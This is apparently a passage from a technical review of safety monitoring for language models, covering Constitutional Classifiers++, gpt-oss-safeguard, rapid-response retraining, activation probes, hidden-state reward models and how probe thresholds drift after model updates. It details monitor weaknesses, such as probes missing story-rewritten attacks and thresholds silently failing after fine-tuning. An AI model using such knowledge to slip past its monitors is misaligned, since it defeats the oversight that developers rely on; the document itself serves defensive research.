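An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request. It first checks the request alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the policy writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced Anthropic's pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. This took no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

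Participants paid to attack the system found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the pair. That is about half the rate, but the evidence is weak because, at the pair's rate, 226,000 attempts would reveal about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The two systems also guarded different policies, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

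They then reduced the compute needed by having a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. The final system uses a probe on the model's activations for the first stage, so the system no longer relies on text alone.

| System | Policy guarded | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
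|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* has two sets of headline figures. The version in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, reports on the system in the bottom row, which used about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. An earlier abstract gives a 5.4-fold reduction in computation and a refusal rate of 0.036%, which match the system in the third row. Anthropic's *Next-generation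 Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic compares the new classifier's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025 and calls it an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new architecture can explain only a small part of that drop.

### Classifiers that take the rules as input

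A conventional safety classifier learns the content rules only from labelled examples, so changing the rules means preparing new examples and training it again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that avoid this retraining. Developers put the content rules in the prompt along with the text to be judged, so they can change a rule by editing the prompt. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

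The models are based on an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching expert judgements. OpenAI says it can change the rules in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new policy, it often starts with strict content rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI's report on how the two models perform, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), gives accuracy on an internal test in which a model must label a text correctly under several sets of rules at once. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The scores look low partly because a single error counts as a failure on the whole text. A classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent sets of rules would score 47%.

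OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, but it doesn't say by how much. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers directly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given written instructions about what to flag. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less, even though they were built from a smaller model. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no special training for this job, so the gap may be smaller for models like gpt-oss-safeguard.

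Written reasoning also takes time. In the same comparison, the version that reasoned before its verdict wrote about 230 to 250 tokens each time, while the other prompted versions wrote one. At 100 tokens per second, that adds more than two seconds if the user waits for the verdict. OpenAI reduces the delay by using small classifiers to select what needs review, and sometimes by running Safety Reasoner in parallel with the option to intervene later. Safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent OpenAI launches.

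Detailed rules take more compute to apply. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses more than 300 lines of rules for harassment alone, and a language model reads all of them for every conversation.

Several systems try to reduce the time classifiers spend reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter classifier to decide when it needs to reason. On content rules it wasn't trained on, its F1 score was 88.2, compared with 88.8 for a general model with 26 billion parameters. (F1 is high only when a classifier catches most violations and most of its flags are correct.) *LPG* (2026) replaces most of the written reasoning with a short series of internal computations. *SingGuard* (2026) has fast, hybrid and slow modes. In slow mode, it followed the supplied rules with 74% accuracy, compared with 65% for a general model.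 *SingGuard* also argues that such classifiers need to learn not to flag risky-looking content that the current rules don't forbid.

Longer and more complicated rules remain difficult. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a conversation and a set of content rules, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right ones in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or imposed extra conditions, and to 12.9% when the rules relied on invented concepts that the prompt defined.

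The last test is deliberately artificial, and a classifier that only has to block or allow a conversation could often be right without naming every broken rule. But the fall from 54.0% to 35.3% comes from exceptions and conditions, which are common in real content rules. Adding an exception takes a minute and no training but can change the verdict under rules that nobody edited, so developers should rerun a labelled test set after every edit.

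### Updating from a few observed attacks

Sometimes a classifier misses a new kind of attack even though its content rules are fine. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well developers could fix this after seeing only a few successful attacks.

The researchers gave the defender one example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an input classifier with 8 billion parameters, on these variations and on harmless questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They then reset the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

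They put the classifier in front of GPT-4o and two smaller open models without changing any of these policies. On average, updating the classifier cut the success rate of the observed strategies by 99.6%, and that of altered versions the classifier had not been trained on by 93.6%. A cheaper defence that filtered requests by text patterns also did well against the observed strategies but much worse against the altered ones. Generating more variations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped less on average.

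The refusal rate rose only slightly, but the harmless test questions also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning probably adapted the classifier to that source. They also prepared the altered attacks in advance, so the results don't show how long an update would hold against an attacker who kept adapting to it. The method can start only after someone notices a successful attack, and the benchmark assumes that developers can detect harmful answers afterwards through a slower check or human review.

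### How the policy still affects a text classifier

A policy update can change the text that a safety classifier has to classify, including its length. Suppose an output classifier wrongly stops 0.05% of harmless 600-token answers. If false alarms are equally likely in every stretch of text and a new policy writes 6,000-token answers, the classifier will wrongly stop about 0.5% of the harmless ones.

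The policy's writing style may also affect how well an output classifier works. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the classifier did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. They think the unfamiliar attacks tended to make the policy write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. They didn't test this, but if they are right, attacks would be harder to detect with a policy that writes fluently under the same conditions.

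How well an output classifier works may also depend on the order in which the policy presents information. In 117 of 10,000 attacks, the classifier stopped the answer only after some harmful information had appeared. A policy that puts the key facts first would give the classifier less text to judge before those facts reach the user.

It is safest to reset the threshold for each new policy, using that policy's own answers. Cunningham and colleagues set both the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, the pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The classifiers, policies and traffic all differed, so the cause is unclear, but thresholds set on WildChat evidently didn't produce the same refusal rate in production.

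New languages and tools can take a classifier beyond its training data. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but only on general-knowledge questions, which doesn't show how well it classifies content in those languages. A classifier for agents also has to judge tool calls and their results, and a series of commands that each look ordinary may do harm together. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its own model with separate existing classifiers for chat, records of agents' actions and custom content rules. Developers who give a chat policy access to tools may therefore need a different classifier, even if the policy's weights haven't changed.

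A classifier may also have less evidence if the old policy reasoned in its answers but the new one reasons in hidden text that developers don't pass to the classifier. Passing that reasoning along would help, but a classifier trained on finished answers might then flag a policy for considering a harmful response and rejecting it.

A policy's refusals also determine which cases reach the output classifier. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests, the policy refuses 900, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful answers to the rest, so five get through. If a new policy refuses only 500, 25 get through, even though the classifier still catches 95%. If the new policy instead refuses all the obvious cases, the classifier receives only the subtle ones and may catch a smaller share, even though the whole system has become safer.

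Replacing the classifier can't improve the policy's answers. The updated classifiers from 2025 wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and a better classifier could let through more answers to those questions. But if the policy gives bad first-aid advice for a chemical burn, a classifier can only block it. To give the user good advice, developers have to change the policy or pick a better answer from several that it writes.

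## What changes when a monitor or reward model shares the policy's representations?

A text classifier is easy to replace because it takes only text from the policy. Some other monitors and reward models read the policy's activations, train some of the same layers, or start as copies of the same pretrained model. Updates spread differently in each case.

### Three kinds of sharing

Suppose one of the policy's activations is 2 for a prompt. The policy's next layer multiplies it by 3, which adds 6 to the output. A probe multiplies the same activation by 0.5 and gets a score of 1. If developers change the probe's weight to 1, its score doubles but the policy's layer still adds 6 to the output, so they can replace the probe as often as they like.

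Updating the policy, however, can change a frozen probe's score, even on a prompt that the policy answers exactly as before. For example, fine-tuning might halve the activation from 2 to 1 and double the next layer's weight from 3 to 6. The policy's output would still be 6, but the probe's score would fall to 0.5.

Now suppose that developers train the monitor and the policy together and let the monitor's training adjust the layers that produce the activation. Write $\theta$ for the weights of those shared layers, $a$ for the policy's remaining weights and $b$ for the monitor's own. Training lowers

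$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}(\theta, a) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{monitor}}(\theta, b),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the monitor's errors count. Both terms depend on $\theta$. If the monitor's loss pushes the activation from 2 to 4, the policy's output rises from 6 to 12 unless the policy's own loss pushes back. Removing this monitor later wouldn't undo its effect on $\theta$. Developers can avoid the problem by letting only the policy's loss adjust $\theta$, which turns the monitor back into an ordinary probe.

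If developers train one copy of a pretrained model as the policy and another as the reward model, changing one copy's weights doesn't change the other's. But both may have inherited the same mistakes from the original model.

| What the parts share | Effect of updating the policy | Effect of updating the monitor or reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's activations | Changes the other part's input at once | None on the policy's weights |
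| Trainable layers | Changes the other part's input at once | Changes the policy |
| A pretrained starting model | None on the other part's weights | None on the policy's weights |

The last column leaves out the effect of training the policy on a reward model's scores, which is the same however the reward model is built.

### Reusing the policy's computation

Running a separate classifier can add about a quarter to the compute needed for each answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) whether Anthropic could get similar accuracy from computation the policy already does.

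The researchers froze the policy and trained a copy of its final layer to label prompts. The policy still uses its original final layer, so developers can retrain or discard the copy without changing the policy's answers. The researchers decided against training the policy itself as a classifier, arguing that this could harm its other abilities, make it harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process, though they did not measure any of these effects.

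They also tried three linear probes. One averages over all the tokens in the prompt. Another scores each token, keeps a moving average in which the newest token counts for half, and reports its peak. The third adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations at the last token. The moving average helps with long prompts. If ten consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the plain average is 0.108, but the moving average reaches 0.899.

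The researchers trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written while attacking other classifiers. For comparison, the researchers also trained separate classifiers of several sizes from the same family, Claude 3 Sonnet. They measured accuracy with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because a monitor that flags more than 10% of harmless prompts is of little use in a product.

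| Method | Extra computation, relative to the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The costs are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The single layer probably did well because it builds on a much larger model. Separate classifiers with the same test accuracy had a lower loss on prompts like those in the training data, which suggests that the larger model's representations helped the single layer generalise to unfamiliar attacks.

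Nobody had attacked these probes directly. The human attackers were trying to beat other classifiers, on Claude 3.5 models, and did not know about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a probe could be less robust under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

### Combining probes with external classifiers

Attackers directly targeted a probe in Anthropic's 2026 system, the most robust of the four in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe reads every layer of the policy. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, it let through about 1.4% of attacks, and versions that read fewer layers did worse.

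Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on labels for whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer while the policy is still writing it. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, so their training loss gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. This way, the probe isn't penalised for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. They also average scores over 16 tokens so that a single outlier can't stop an answer.

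On its own, the probe nearly matched an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores worked much better, blocking more attacks than either did alone and more than averaging two external classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

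The likely reason is that the probe makes different mistakes. On the attack exchanges, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second external classifier's scores did, even though all three learned from the same kind of data. An external classifier has to work out what a disguised request means, while a probe can use the policy's own interpretation. If an attacker teaches the policy a private code, the policy has to decode the request to answer it, and the meaning may then show up in its activations.

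In the production system, the probe scores every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

This formula makes the whole system depend on the policy's current weights. If an update to the policy lowers the probe's scores by 3, the final scores fall by 1.65, even though the external classifier hasn't changed. Some harmful exchanges would also score too low to reach the external classifier. If the update raised the probe's scores instead, far more than 5.5% of traffic might need the second check, which uses more compute. Developers can keep the external classifier when they change the policy, but they have to recheck the probe, both thresholds and the weights that combine the scores.

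### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for attempts to carry out cyberattacks.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. When trained on short prompts, an existing probe design that learns how much weight to give each token missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut this to 1.3%, but training then took 22 times the resources. The researchers' preferred probe uses the highest score from any window of ten tokens, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a short harmful passage. It missed 3.0% of these attacks after training only on short prompts.

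The paper combines the error rates on nine test sets into one figure that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe's combined error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Sending Flash only the prompts with uncertain probe scores gave a lower error than either method alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The paper gives the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide enough that the ranking of these methods is uncertain.

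The probe is much weaker against attackers who adapt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the preferred probe missed 42% of them, compared with 21% for the prompted Flash classifier.

Kramár and colleagues don't report testing a probe after an update to Gemini, so their deployment is evidence that probes can work in a large product, but not that they keep working when the model changes. Their account suggests that developers could reuse the training set, which had only 3,175 prompts, because its labels remain valid whatever the policy. The researchers saved activations to disk so that they could try new probe designs quickly, but those activations can't be used to fit a probe to new policy weights, so developers would have to run the prompts through the new policy.

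A probe's design may carry over to a new model even when its weights don't. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The resulting designs also did well when the researchers trained them from scratch on a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and on unrelated tasks such as classifying news, so developers probably don't need to repeat the search for every release.

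### A reward model that reads the policy's hidden states

Reward models usually take only text as input, so they can score any policy's answers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give up this generality to help the reward model adapt as the policy changes. Their method, R2M, adds the policy's hidden states (its last-layer activations) to the reward model's input.

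The reward model first reads the prompt and answer as usual and produces a vector $H$, which an ordinary reward model would convert directly into a score. R2M uses $H$ to search the policy's hidden states for relevant information. This step, called cross-attention, assigns a weight to each token's hidden state and combines them into a second vector, $\hat H$. The reward model then scores the mixture

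$$H_{\text{final}} = \omega H + (1-\omega)\hat H.$$

At the start of training, $\omega$ is 1, so the policy's hidden states have no effect. $\omega$ then falls gradually to a set minimum as the new components learn to use those states.

After each policy update, R2M also updates the reward model. It treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a labelled comparison, so nobody has to label new answers, and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term meant to spread out the scores. The updates take little compute because they change only the cross-attention and the final scoring layer, while the language model that makes up most of the reward model stays frozen.

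Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same prompt. They measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 22.9% |
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4% |
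| Ordinary, with further training on preference data first | 30.5% |
| Ordinary, with only its scoring layer updated | 31.0% |
| R2M, never updated | 24.4% |
| R2M, with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

On summaries written by a 2.8-billion-parameter model, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. It also improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. Accuracy was 72.3% for the original reward model, fell to 69.2% when the researchers added the untrained components, and rose to 78.6% after training.

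The comparison with noise suggests that the hidden states contain useful information, but a reward model can't use them until it has learned how. Without updates, adding them made the reward model worse than one that read only text.

One weakness of R2M is that its training comparisons come from its own scores. If the top-scoring answer contains an invented citation, the update trains the reward model to prefer that answer more strongly. The extra loss term can't correct this, because it favours score patterns in which one answer stands out, whether or not that answer is good. It also standardises the scores, so scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 have the same effect as 0, 1 and 2. The gains on GPT-4's held-out labels are evidence that such errors didn't dominate in these runs, which used policies of at most 8 billion parameters.

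R2M makes the reward model harder to use without the policy. An answer's score depends on which version of the policy supplied the hidden states, so the same text can score differently at two points in training. Developers need the matching versions of both models to reproduce an old score, and they have to run text from another source through the policy before scoring it. A new policy with hidden states of a different size wouldn't fit the cross-attention weights. These limitations matter little during a single training run, but they make R2M a poor choice for developers who want one reward model to compare successive policies, or to pick answers from a policy it wasn't trained with.

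### Errors from a common base model

When a reward model or monitor starts from the same pretrained model as the policy, developers can still update each one separately, but they may all be wrong about the same things. If a policy and its reward model both learned the same false claim in pretraining, the policy may state it and the reward model may score it highly. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons will help only if some of those comparisons are relevant to that claim.

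The best measurements come from language models that judge other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with known correct answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own provider or family.

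Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

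*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of judge from different vendors. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judge, even when set to high effort, so using one to check the other brought only small gains. Similar pretraining could explain this, but so could a shared tendency to read the instructions too literally, or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

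Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ judges provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, that is 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors.

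A modest correlation between errors also matters for a single pair. Suppose a policy and a judge are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. With a correlation of 0.21, both would be wrong on 7.4%, so the judge would be wrong on nearly twice as many of the questions the policy gets wrong.

These experiments tested judges rather than reward models trained on human comparisons. That training might remove some inherited errors, particularly on subjects the comparisons cover well. A direct test would train reward models from several base models on the same comparisons, then check which ones overrate a particular policy's mistakes. Until someone runs that test, the judge results are a good reason to check a reward model against human labels or known answers, even if it comes from a different model family than the policy.

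### Refitting, retesting and fallback

A monitor that reads the policy's activations has to be refit for each release, but it usually saves more computation than the refitting uses. Suppose developers refit a probe by running 70,000 prompts, averaging 1,000 tokens each, through the new policy once. That is 70 million tokens. A separate classifier that adds 25% to the policy's computation would use as much after 280 million tokens of ordinary traffic, which a popular product could handle in a day.

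Testing is likely to take more work. The 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's 2026 system tested only one probe on one policy. A refitted probe may have different weaknesses that automated tests on old attacks might not reveal. This matters most when developers have to change the policy quickly, because they may not have time for another round of human testing.

An external text classifier can monitor traffic until the new probe is ready. In Anthropic's system, the classifier would have to score all the traffic during that time instead of 5.5%, which would take about 18 times as much compute. It would also need its own threshold, because the usual one applies to the combined score. Developers can set that threshold in advance so that they can release an urgent policy update without relying on a stale probe.

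## Does an activation probe still work after the model is updated, and can it be repaired?

A frozen probe usually keeps working after developers quantise the policy. After fine-tuning, it may rank prompts less accurately, or rank them as well as before but flag far more or far fewer of them. Developers can usually repair both problems, but each needs its own test and repair.

### How well frozen probes rank prompts

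Duan tested the ranking on two small open chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA fine-tunes on general instructions, safety, and removing personal information from text, respectively. Three more were the same fine-tunes merged into the policy's weights. The last was a safety fine-tune using QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

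The benchmark has 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and probe. The table uses Duan's AUROC criteria from earlier, under which a fall of 0.05 is a large drop and a probe with a final value below 0.70 is unusable.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
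| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the LoRA changes into the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the system applies them. QLoRA did the most damage, but its row covers only safety fine-tuning, while the LoRA rows average three kinds of fine-tuning. The table therefore can't show how much of the extra damage comes from starting with a quantised model.

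The cells come from only 84 combinations of model, task and update, each repeated at six layers with five probes. Duan's confidence intervals treat the cells as independent, so they are probably too narrow. Even so, the contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is very large and appears in both models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) adds some support from a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Storing that model's weights at 8 or 4 bits changed the separation between safety-related concepts in its activations by at most 4.4%.

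The probe's task mattered almost as much as the kind of update. These figures cover all twelve kinds, including quantisation.

| Probe's task | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Detect harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Tell high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
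| Tell unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

The personal-information probes started with the lowest AUROC, so a smaller fall could make them unusable. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the policy to treat personal information differently, which probably changed the activations these probes read. Similarly, the harmful-request probes degraded mainly after safety fine-tuning and barely changed after privacy fine-tuning.

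The last task in the table, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, is an apparent exception because safety fine-tuning hardly affected it. Its labels record whether a request is safe, not whether the policy refuses it, so the result doesn't show that a frozen probe can still predict refusals after training changes which requests the policy refuses.

AUROC also understates the damage for monitors that must raise few false alarms. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The 11.7-point figure is rough because the test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two prompts.

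### The signal moves but survives

A frozen probe could fail because fine-tuning removed the information it needs or changed how that information is represented. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations for 42 cells. These probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information had survived in those cells.

Other experiments also found that probes were more accurate after post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted probes for truth to OLMo-3, an open model with publicly released intermediate versions. The probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the base model, whatever the number of labels. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probe accuracy on OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning.

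If the signal has only moved, developers can translate the new activations back into the old form and keep the probe. This is realignment. They run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new policies and save the activations at the probe's layer, $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$. They then fit a matrix $A$ that turns one into the other, for example by minimising

$$\sum_x \lVert A\,h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

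In the earlier example, where an update halves an activation from 2 to 1, the fitted map would double it back to 2, and the old probe's score would return to 1. Fitting the map doesn't require labeling prompts as harmful or harmless, because the old activations serve as the target.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. Personal-information probes scored 0.855 before the update, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and scored 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment. Harmful-request probes scored 0.951 originally and 0.954 or higher after realignment. When Duan shuffled the prompts so that the old and new activations no longer matched, realignment made the probes worse,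 as expected if the map depends on real correspondences between them.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also trained models to predict how much each probe's AUROC would change, using only information available before the update. The inputs included the probe's task and layer, its original accuracy, and the distance between the two classes in the old activations. For a family of updates left out of the training data, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. For a policy left out of the training data, the gap was much smaller (0.67 against 0.64), which isn't surprising because the experiment had only two policies.

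A developer with hundreds of probes could use such predictions to decide which to check first. When only 30% of the cells could be checked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the simpler methods did. Prediction saves little for a single probe, because measuring it again only requires running some stored prompts through the new policy once.

### Whether a 1% threshold stays at 1%

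Duan measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate, which requires setting the threshold separately for each version of the policy. In practice, developers may keep the old threshold, and Shire and Kim tested what happens when they do.

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts on 3,200 examples, averaging activations over each prompt's tokens. They set each threshold to flag at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts, then replaced the policy without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them with two datasets each, for a total of 18 comparisons. They repeated each comparison with five probes and 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts, and counted a failure if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

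Six of the comparisons show the range. The second column is the ratio averaged over all divisions, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of two average rates.

| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base to Instruct v0.1 | 17.4× | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2 base to supervised model | 5.9× | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
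| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base | 3.2× | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base to Instruct | 1.6× | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2 supervised model to DPO model | 1.05× | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06× | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The top row shows the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% described earlier. The probe was not stale by Duan's criteria in any of the 18 comparisons. In the bottom row, the probe raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts. AUROC fell by less than 0.006 in both cases, which did not reveal that one monitor had become too strict and the other too lenient.

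Failures were much more common in the first phase of the study than in the second. In the first phase, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, which covered new releases of chat models and individual steps of post-training, the rate at least doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

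The results don't establish that ordinary updates to a chat model are fairly safe, because the phases differ in other ways. Shire and Kim gave every model the bare text of the prompt in the first phase, but in the second they used chat models' usual template, which adds markers and sometimes a system message. The template changed in both of the second-phase updates that doubled the false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim read only the last position of the templated prompt, one rate at least halved and the other stayed within the limits. They also chose a new layer for each probe in that test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reading position, but it shows how much the number of failures depends on the setup.

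The first phase is also less realistic, since few developers would serve a chat model without its template. The 15% figure is therefore more useful as evidence that AUROC can miss a serious failure than as an estimate of the effect of a routine product update.

To separate the effect of training from such differences, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one base model, Mistral-7B, themselves. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Harmless prompts had moved towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. The rates were closer to target after 100 steps than after 25. Each dataset had only one training run, but a short fine-tune can evidently be enough to invalidate a threshold.

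### Why AUROC can miss the problem

Duan's results are compatible with Shire and Kim's because scores can cross the threshold without changing their order, as in the earlier nine-prompt example. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) also separates the order of the scores from their position when it tests probes after fine-tuning on a few samples.

Suppose harmless and harmful prompts both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that their averages are 0 and 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the standard formula for AUROC in this case,

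$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. With $d = 3$, the AUROC is 0.983. The threshold does not appear in the formula.

| Effect of the update | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
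| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.2% | 57% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1 | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% |

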